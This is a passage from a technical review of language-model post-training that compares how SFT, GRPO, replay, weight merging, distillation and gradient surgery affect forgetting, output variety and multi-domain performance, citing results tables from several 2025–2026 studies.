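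For language models, the $R^2$ was 0.71. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found an even weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52, which squares to an $R^2$ of 0.27. The two $R^2$ values are only roughly comparable, because Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a curve and the correlation assumes a straight line.

Chen and colleagues calculated their correlation from the 18 runs in the next table. Each cell shows the average number of points lost on other tasks, followed by the KL divergence on the training task. "Self-SFT" trains on the starting model's own correct answers, while SFT uses answers from a 70B Llama model. Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle.

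| Model | Trained on | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | IFEval | 6.9 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 61.1 | 1.6 / 2.6 |
| | MMLU | 34.6 / 39.3 | 28.9 / 48.4 | 0.3 / 4.1 |
| | Countdown | 25.3 / 796.7 | 24.2 / 1,254.7 | −0.6 / 70.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | IFEval | 3.0 / 25.0 | 6.2 / 47.8 | 0.6 / 1.5 |
| | MMLU | 14.0 / 3.0 | 11.9 / 9.2 | 0.5 / 0.4 |
| | Countdown | 19.5 / 896.1 | 29.5 / 846.6 | 0.9 / 34.9 |

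Pooling the three tasks weakens the correlation between divergence and loss, because divergences are many times larger on Countdown than on the other tasks but losses are not. Within individual tasks, the correlation is 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown, though each figure comes from only six runs. Estimating the divergence from 100 examples may also have added noise.

Much of the agreement between divergence and forgetting within tasks comes from GRPO, which has little of either almost everywhere. Divergence is a poor guide to whether SFT or Self-SFT does more harm. The version with the larger divergence forgot more in only two of the six combinations of model and task. Divergence can thus help a developer notice that a run has moved unusually far on a given task, but a threshold that works for one task may be useless for another.

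Self-SFT is also hard to reconcile with the theory. Its training data are the starting model's answers with the wrong ones removed, which is the closest correct distribution in the example above. Yet on MMLU it moved the Llama model almost ten times as far as GRPO did, and the model lost 34.6 points elsewhere. Training for two epochs on a fixed set of answers probably made the model overfit them. Chen and colleagues found that SFT caused far less forgetting when they generated new answers from the current model at the start of each epoch. This takes less computation than generating them at every step, as reinforcement learning does.

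The two studies agree on the main result. Chen and colleagues trained 7B and 8B models on the same three tasks. Models trained with SFT lost 5.6 to 38.5 points on other tasks, while those trained with GRPO lost at most 3.4. Removing the KL penalty made little difference except for Llama models trained on IFEval.

### Severe losses under reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can cause a model to forget a lot even when it forgets less than it would with SFT. Kumar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-VL models, which read both images and text, on navigation, medical images or puzzles. They tested models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters on ten other benchmarks each. After GRPO on medical images, the 2B model answered 99.8% of the medical questions correctly, but its score on a test of counting objects had fallen by 67.4%. It still wrote fluent, well-organised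 reasoning, but it described objects that weren't in the picture, took shortcuts or stopped checking its counts. These errors make it unlikely that the fall was only a problem of answer format.

The largest drop in the study was on DocVQA, a test of reading documents, where a 4B model's score fell 94.1%, from 64.4 to 3.8. That run combined a variant of GRPO with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which is meant to prevent forgetting by estimating which weights matter most to the starting model and penalising changes to them. Kumar and colleagues attribute the failure to making this estimate only once, since within about 120 of the 600 steps, training had moved the model out of the range where the estimate is reliable.

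These losses can occur alongside the results from language models, partly because averages hide them. Kumar and colleagues ranked the benchmarks from largest loss to largest gain and found severe losses on some even where the mean was flat. A prediction of average forgetting would also miss these losses. Adding a KL penalty on the training prompts didn't reliably help, and one run with the penalty still lost 36% on its worst benchmark.

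The new tasks may also have been less familiar to the models. By the formula above, a model that is correct 40% of the time has to move at least 0.92 to be always correct, while one that is correct 1% of the time has to move at least 4.6. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, the counterpart of reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new target was far from anything the model already did. Kumar and colleagues ran a version of the clothing-and-digits experiment in which the network had learned only clothing before it was trained on digits. Training with GRPO then cut its accuracy on clothing from 88.7% to 16.7%.

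Most of this evidence concerns models that process images. Kumar and colleagues found that reinforcement learning caused far less forgetting in four text-only models, so an ordinary run on a text-only model probably won't cause losses of 67%.

### What each remedy costs

The remedy that Kumar and colleagues propose uses random text. Before training, they feed the model 1,280 sequences of random tokens and record what it predicts after each one. During training, they add a penalty if the predictions on these "content-free anchors" change:

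$$\frac{\lambda}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} w_j\,\Big\|\,\mathbb{E}_{v\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid c_j)}[\phi(v)] - \mathbb{E}_{v\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid c_j)}[\phi(v)]\,\Big\|^2 .$$

Here $c_j$ is one of $M$ stretches of random text, and $\phi(v)$ is the list of numbers the model uses to represent token $v$. Tokens with similar meanings have similar lists, so swapping one for a near-synonym counts as only a small change. The weight $w_j$ is largest where the starting model was choosing between a few likely tokens.

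Random text can work because the penalty only requires enough different inputs to reveal changes in the model's behaviour. The model's output doesn't have to make sense. With this penalty, the worst loss ranged from 0.1% to 9.1% across the nine combinations of model size and subject. Real images and text protected abilities better with 320 anchors, but random text protected them equally well with 640. On six benchmarks from outside the original suite, the worst loss was 7.4%. Random anchors offer less protection to abilities that directly conflict with the new task.

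Random anchors reduced target-task gains only slightly. The 2B model trained on navigation gained more on that task with random anchors than with any other method, though each training step took about 11% longer. Adding the anchors to SFT cut its largest loss on any single task from 78.8% to 9.1% but also reduced the gain on the target task. Nearly every configuration was trained only once, so small differences between methods on the target task may be due to chance.

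Another remedy is to replay general data during training. Phan, Yang and colleagues (*Beyond Reasoning Gains*, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on visual reasoning problems with and without general data. Their method, RECAP, also adjusts the weight of each training objective. The next table gives the mean of four reasoning benchmarks, the scores on LISA (marking the part of an image that a description refers to) and OCRBench v2 (reading text in images), and the mean of all nine benchmarks.

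| Training | Reasoning | LISA | OCRBench v2 | Mean of nine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting checkpoint | 30.8 | 65.1 | 39.5 | 46.4 |
| Reasoning data only | 41.2 | 57.6 | 38.6 | 52.9 |
| With general data | 38.9 | 65.2 | 38.1 | 51.6 |
| With general data and a KL penalty | 36.5 | 65.1 | 39.6 | 50.1 |
| RECAP | 41.7 | 67.2 | 39.7 | 54.7 |

Training on reasoning data alone raised the average score by 6.5 points, but the score on LISA fell by 7.6. Phan and colleagues call the forgetting significant, but scores fell on only two of the nine benchmarks, and the other, OCRBench v2, fell by less than a point.

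Adding general data restored the LISA score but lowered reasoning by 2.3 points, and the KL penalty lowered it by another 2.5. RECAP kept the whole reasoning gain. However, the general data included exercises in locating objects in images, which are close to what LISA tests. The result therefore shows that practising a skill preserves it, but not that replay protects skills the developer didn't think of.

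RECAP gives each of the $K$ training goals a score $s_k$, which is higher if progress on that goal is still fast or unsteady, and then weights it by

$$\lambda_k = \frac{K\,e^{s_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}, \qquad T=5.$$

Once training settles, most scores are close to 1 and the most unsteady is about 1.3, so its weight is only $e^{0.3/5} \approx 1.06$ times that of the others. A difference this small seems unlikely to explain all of RECAP's 2.8-point lead in reasoning over ordinary replay.

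Replay worked less consistently in *CapTrack*, where including general data reduced some losses of ability and increased others. Averaging the trained weights with the starting ones, or training with LoRA, reduced forgetting but also reduced the gain in legal tasks. Kumar and colleagues found the same trade-off for weight averaging, which Lin and colleagues had favoured for RLHF.

### Less varied answers

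A model can also lose variety while its accuracy rises. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured this in the 7B Olmo 3 models, whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage. For each prompt in 15 tasks, they sampled 16 answers and turned each into a vector $e_i$ that represents its meaning. Their main measure is the average distance between pairs of answers:

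$$D = \frac{2}{16\times 15}\sum_{i<j}\big(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\big).$$

The next table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety. The Think models reason at length before answering, the Instruct models answer directly, and the RL-Zero models went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

| Model line | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Variety left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
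| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

RLVR changed variety little in all three lines, and most of the loss came earlier. The effect of SFT depended on its data. Think's SFT data came from two teacher models, and training on it removed 62% of the variety. Instruct's SFT stage started from the Think SFT checkpoint but used data from a wider range of sources, and variety recovered from 38% to 62% of the original level. DPO then removed more variety from Instruct than from Think, which had less left. The RL-Zero models kept their variety but were much less accurate, scoring 50 to 61% on GSM8K, compared with 93% for Think.

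Some loss of variety is welcome, because wrong answers differ from one another and training removes them. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety again among correct answers only. On HumanEval, less than 10% of the loss remained, so nearly all of it came from removing errors. On mathematics, 57 to 64% of the loss remained, and on IFEval, 83% did.

Less varied answers reduce the benefit of sampling more than once. On HumanEval, Think beat Instruct by 87.7 to 81.2 with one attempt, but Instruct won by 98.2 to 95.7 with 16 attempts each. In algebra, an RL-Zero model and the Think model with its reasoning turned off both scored about 49%. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied as Think's, and a majority vote over 16 answers raised its score by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think.

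The loss of variety matters most where there is no single right answer. In 16 attempts at a story, the pretrained model produced the equivalent of 6.9 distinct ones, while Think and Instruct produced about 2.6. A language-model judge still preferred the trained models' stories more than 97% of the time, because it compared stories one at a time. On PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested moral and political questions, Think lost 78% of its variety. This measure can't identify which viewpoints disappeared.

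Turning off the reasoning lowered accuracy on hard tasks but didn't restore variety at any stage. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights, so developers who want varied answers have to preserve that variety during training, for example by drawing SFT data from more teachers.

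## Training one model for several domains

The surest way to improve a model in a subject is to train it on that subject, so a developer who needs mathematics, programming and instruction following can train on all three instead of hoping that gains in one will spread. But training on each domain changes the same weights, so improving the model in one domain may make it worse in another. Wu and colleagues compared three ways of combining domains in one model.

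### Merging, mixing and distilling

Merging and distillation both start from experts, which are copies of the starting checkpoint that have each had RLVR in a single domain. If $\theta_0$ stands for the starting weights and $\theta_i$ for the weights of expert $i$, the difference $\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_0$ records everything that expert's training changed. Merging adds these differences together:

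$$\theta_{\text{merge}} = \theta_0 + \lambda\sum_i \tau_i.$$

With five experts, $\lambda = 0.2$ gives the average of their weights, and $\lambda = 1$ adds each expert's weight changes in full. Wu and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.6$. The calculation takes minutes and requires no further training.

Mixed RL needs no experts. A single run draws each question from domain $i$ with probability $p_i$, and that domain's verifier $v_i$ scores the answers:

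$$\max_\theta\; \sum_i p_i\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_i,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[v_i(x,y)\big].$$

The developer has to choose the proportions $p_i$, which decide how much practice the model gets in each domain.

Multi-teacher distillation uses the experts as teachers. A student model, which begins as the starting checkpoint, answers a question from domain $i$, and the expert for that domain works out how probable it would have made each token. Let $a_t$ be the probability that the student gave to token $t$ of its answer, and $b_t$ the probability that the expert gives it. Training then lowers

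$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \log\frac{a_t}{b_t}\Big],$$

which is the KL divergence of the student from the expert. If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher 10%, the log-ratio is $\log 5 \approx 1.61$ and the update makes the token less probable. If the teacher gave it 80%, the log-ratio is −0.47 and the token becomes more probable. The student gets a signal at every token, whereas a verifier gives one reward for the whole answer. However, the objective doesn't reward correct answers, so the student has no incentive to surpass its teachers.

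A developer can use both signals in one run. In *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026), Tencent's Yuanbao team found that reinforcement learning on web search alone lowered most of a model's general scores, particularly in mathematics, science and logic. The team then used ordinary GRPO rewards for search questions and four expert teachers for everything else. It reports that the final model scored higher than its foundation model on a wide range of general tests.

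### The same experts, combined three ways

Wu and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and from Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off. They covered mathematics, science, code, instruction following and "agent" tasks, in which the model calls software tools. Each expert trained for 300 steps and the mixed run for 800. They sampled 32 answers to every test question. These are the 4B results, with BFCL testing tool calls:

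| Benchmark | Starting checkpoint | Experts | Merging | Mixed RL | Distillation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025 | 49.1 | 52.3 | 54.9 | 53.0 | 51.2 |
| AIME 2026 | 53.1 | 58.4 | 61.6 | 59.0 | 57.5 |
| GPQA | 57.2 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 61.1 | 62.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 58.9 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 63.9 | 63.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 59.6 | 63.7 | 63.9 | 64.1 | 63.1 |
| IFEval | 83.8 | 89.8 | 88.3 | 85.9 | 89.2 |
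| IFBench | 30.3 | 49.0 | 41.0 | 39.8 | 47.3 |
| BFCL | 63.9 | 72.2 | 71.8 | 71.3 | 72.4 |
| Average | 57.0 | 63.9 | 63.7 | 62.3 | 63.3 |

(The experts' column combines five models, each tested only in its own domain.)

Every combined model beat its starting checkpoint on all eight benchmarks, at both model sizes. These results meet the strictest standard for improvement, that no score falls, but all eight benchmarks test domains used in training.

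The averages don't show which method is best. At 4B, merging came first and mixed RL last, but at 8B mixed RL came first with 54.6, ahead of merging (53.7) and distillation (53.2). Each result comes from a single training run. If the averages vary between seeds as much as they did in *SD-Search*, the difference between two runs has a standard error of about 1.1 points, and the largest gap here is 1.4 points.

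The methods differ more on single benchmarks. On IFBench at 4B, distillation kept most of the expert's gain, while merging and mixed RL lost nearly half of it. On AIME 2025 at 8B, mixed RL scored 45.7 and distillation 37.1, the largest gap in the study at 8.6 points. Distillation scored close to its teachers in almost every case, so it preserved their instruction following but missed the further gains in mathematics that the other methods made.

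Mixed RL's weak IFBench score may be due more to the data mixture than to the method. Instruction following made up 19% of the mixed data, so the run used about 19,500 such prompts, compared with 38,400 for the expert. When Wu and colleagues compared the two models after equal numbers of these prompts, their scores were close. The team took the mixture's proportions from an earlier study and didn't tune them.

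They did test several values of $\lambda$ for merging, on the evaluation benchmarks themselves. At 8B the choice matters a great deal, since the plain average of the experts' weights scored only 43.9, against 42.0 for the starting checkpoint. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.3 to 1 also lengthened answers from about 2,000 to 7,300 tokens, and the model switched to its thinking mode more often. They chose 0.6 to limit this, but answers were already longer than the experts' at about 0.5. Some of merging's lead over the 8B mathematics expert may therefore come from longer reasoning.

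The choice may depend on compute more often than on scores. At 4B, training the five experts took 5,220 GPU-hours and distilling them took another 741, while the mixed run took 3,042.

### Which domains help each other

The mathematics and science experts also improved in each other's domains. At 4B, mathematics training raised GPQA by 4.6 points, nearly as much as science training did (5.0). Science training raised AIME 2026 by 4.3 points at 4B and 4.5 at 8B, compared with 25.3 from mathematics training at 8B. Wu and colleagues also count code among the domains that reinforce one another, but the evidence for that is weak, because mathematics training raised the LiveCodeBench scores by at most 1 point.

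Training on instruction following did the clearest harm, lowering the 4B model's BFCL score from 63.9 to 54.1. The 8B model's score fell by only 0.9 points. Training on agent tasks left instruction following almost unchanged at both sizes.

Wu and colleagues then asked whether the weights show the same pattern. They measured the angle between two experts' weight changes by its cosine,

$$\cos(i,j) = \frac{\tau_i\cdot\tau_j}{\|\tau_i\|\,\|\tau_j\|},$$

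which is 1 if both experts moved in the same direction and 0 if they moved at right angles. In a middle layer, the cosine for mathematics and science was 0.022 at 4B and 0.051 at 8B. For mathematics and code it was about 0.01, and for any pair that included instruction following or agent tasks it was at most 0.0023 in size. All of these angles are within three degrees of a right angle. But two random directions among 100 million weights would typically have a cosine of about 0.0001, so the value for mathematics and science is far from chance.

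The angle between two domains' weight changes is a better guide to when training on one helps the other than to when it does harm. Instruction following and agent tasks changed the weights at almost exactly right angles, yet this pair produced the worst damage. Only one of the two was harmed, which a cosine can't show because it is the same in both directions. The angle also doesn't predict how much of a gain merging will keep. The changes for both domains are nearly at right angles to all the others, but the merged 4B model kept 57% of the expert's gain on IFBench and 95% on BFCL.

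All three combined 4B models scored above 71 on BFCL, so including agent tasks was enough to prevent the loss.

### More reliable or more capable

On the two AIME exams, the trained 4B models scored 4.5 to 6.9 points higher than the starting checkpoint with one attempt per problem. The lead shrank as the number of attempts grew, and at pass@32 none of the combined models was distinguishable from the starting checkpoint. Wu and colleagues conclude that training made existing solutions more likely and added no new ones. With only 60 problems, though, a real gain could go undetected. If each problem counts as either solved or unsolved, a paired test can't reach significance unless a model solves at least six more problems than the checkpoint, a gain of 10 percentage points.

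In mathematics, then, "better" here means more reliable. This helps someone who asks once and can't check the answer, but it adds little for someone who can run the starting checkpoint 32 times and use a program to pick out the correct solution.

The team also tested the 4B models on two abilities outside the training domains: recalling facts (SimpleQA-Verified) and reasoning over about 100,000 tokens of documents (AA-LCR). No combined model scored below the starting checkpoint on either test. Neither test covers safety, other languages or open-ended writing, where other kinds of post-training have caused losses.

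Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *To Mix or To Merge*, found that after mixed RL, a model was much worse at judging whether its own worked solutions were correct, a loss that their nine benchmarks didn't reveal. The average score for judging solutions was 83.3 before RLVR, 82.3 after merging, 81.0 after distillation and 58.1 after mixed RL. When the mixed model saw only its final answers, it judged them about as well as before. Each model judged different solutions, so the tasks weren't equally hard, but that seems unlikely to explain a 25-point drop.

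In that study, mixed RL scored about as well on the benchmarks as distilling or merging separately trained experts. The study covered the same five domains and started from a 4B pretrained model after SFT on 14 million examples. Mixed RL averaged 61.2, distillation 61.6 and the best form of weight merging 61.0. Mixed RL used only 58% of the GPU-hours needed to train and distil the experts, and it beat the instruction-following expert on IFBench, 61.2 to 59.5. Training on instruction following alone raised AIME 2024 from 56.0 to 67.8 and did not lower the BFCL score. The conflict that Wu and colleagues saw therefore does not always arise between the two domains, and it probably depends on the starting checkpoint.

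*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), which describes a corporate assistant, reports that joint GRPO consistently weakened instruction following in preliminary experiments, so the developers merged experts instead.

### Training on one domain after another

A developer can also train on the domains one at a time, in which case the order matters. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on 5,000 prompts each from mathematics, science and logic. They tried all six orders and a mixture of all three, then repeated the experiment with puzzles in place of logic.

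| Training | With logic | With puzzles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three single-domain models | 69.7 | 47.1 |
| Best order | 69.3 | 47.0 |
| Worst order | 56.3 | 41.4 |
| Mixture | 71.9 | 47.7 |

(The paper prints 69.99 for the best order with logic, but its three scores average 69.3.)

The mixture scored higher overall than every training order in both settings. Its lead was small in the setting with puzzles. In the setting with logic, its lead depended on its logic score of 95.4, compared with 87.3 for the best order. The best order scored higher in mathematics, with 84.0 compared with 80.4 for the mixture.

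Much of the order effect depends on whether science is trained before or after mathematics. GPQA scores were between 36 and 39 whenever science came after mathematics and between 26 and 32 whenever it came before. In a two-domain run, mathematics training cut the GPQA score from 38.3 to 25.4, about what guessing among four choices would give. The science training questions were all multiple-choice, so part of this loss may come from forgetting the answer format rather than the science.

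Early training can also limit what a model learns later. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics and then on chat. It scored 9.6 points lower on chat than a model trained only on chat. With the order reversed, it scored only 1.3 points lower on mathematics than a model trained only on mathematics, but it lost much of its chat ability. Mathematics training usually made the model's outputs less varied, so it could explore less when chat training began.

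### Remedies for conflict

Mixed training can run into conflict within a single step. Suppose $g_m$ is the gradient for mathematics and $g_c$ the gradient for chat. If $g_m\cdot g_c$ is negative, a step that helps one hurts the other. Gradient surgery removes the opposing part from each, so that for mathematics

$$g_m' = g_m - \frac{g_m\cdot g_c}{\|g_c\|^2}\,g_c.$$

Cai and colleagues apply this separately to each module of the network, because agreement in one module can hide conflict in another. They report that it beats ordinary mixing by an average of 4.3 points on a Llama model and 4.5 on a Qwen model.

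Two other teams compared gradient surgery with their own methods. In *One Step, One Lead*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the damage comes from one training step undoing the previous one. Their method gives one domain extra weight at each step and discourages raising the probability of tokens that the previous step made less likely.

Zhang, Wu and Lu (2026), in *CARE-RL*, train on instruction following, then chat, then mathematics. After each stage they store the main directions $Q_i$ in which the weights moved. They split every later update into a part $s_iQ_i$ along each stored direction and a remainder $\delta_\perp$, and change it to

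$$\tilde\delta = \delta_\perp + 1.2\sum_{s_i>0}s_iQ_i + 0.2\sum_{s_i<0}s_iQ_i.$$

Movement that would reverse earlier learning shrinks by 80%, and movement that continues it grows by 20%. *CARE-RL* also introduces a reward model that determines how to judge the answers to each chat prompt before scoring them.

| Study | Starting model | Ordinary mixing | Gradient surgery | Study's own method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
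| Lin and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 43.0 | 45.6 | 48.2 |
| Lin and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 35.1 | 32.7 | 37.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 44.2 | 45.9 | 47.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 47.8 | 49.3 | 50.7 |

Gradient surgery gained less in these studies than in its inventors' tests, and in one case it did worse than ordinary mixing. Each study's own method came first, but the margins should be interpreted cautiously. On Qwen3-8B-Base, adding a small KL penalty to ordinary mixing raised the average score to 37.0, achieving most of the new method's gain. The penalty hardly helped the 30B model, where ordinary mixing had lowered the LiveCodeBench score from 33.1 to 26.0 and the new method raised it to 45.3.

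About half of *CARE-RL*'s advantage over plain training in the same domain order comes from its reward model. The Qwen3-4B average is 50.7 with the full method and 48.3 with plain training. Without the reward model, the average falls to 49.5, slightly below the 49.8 that Zhang and colleagues measured for a distillation method. These results come from one training seed and one order of domains.

Another approach is to change which questions the model sees as it learns. *FEAST* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared random sampling from a six-domain pool with five adaptive methods. At 1.7 billion parameters, four of the five averaged below random sampling. One of them left the logic score at 1.5, compared with 34.2 for random sampling. Adaptive methods select more of the questions that currently produce a strong learning signal, so they can draw too few from a domain in which the model still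 fails almost everything.

*FEAST* guarantees weak domains a share of the training. It beat random sampling by 0.75 points with a 1.7B model and by 1.04 points with an 8B model. The gain at 1.7B is probably real, since the standard error of the difference is about 0.13 over three seeds. The gain at 8B is less certain, because there were only two seeds and the standard error is about 0.7.

The remedies have usually beaten an ordinary mixture by roughly 1 to 5 points, but none of these studies compared them with a well-tuned mixture. Lin and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues gave each domain an equal number of prompts, Zhu and colleagues sampled their pool at random, and Cai and colleagues tried three ratios of mathematics to chat. Every mixture did worse than the single-domain models, so changing the proportions may not remove the conflict entirely. It could still narrow the remedies' lead,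 especially where a domain does poorly because the model has seen too few of its prompts.
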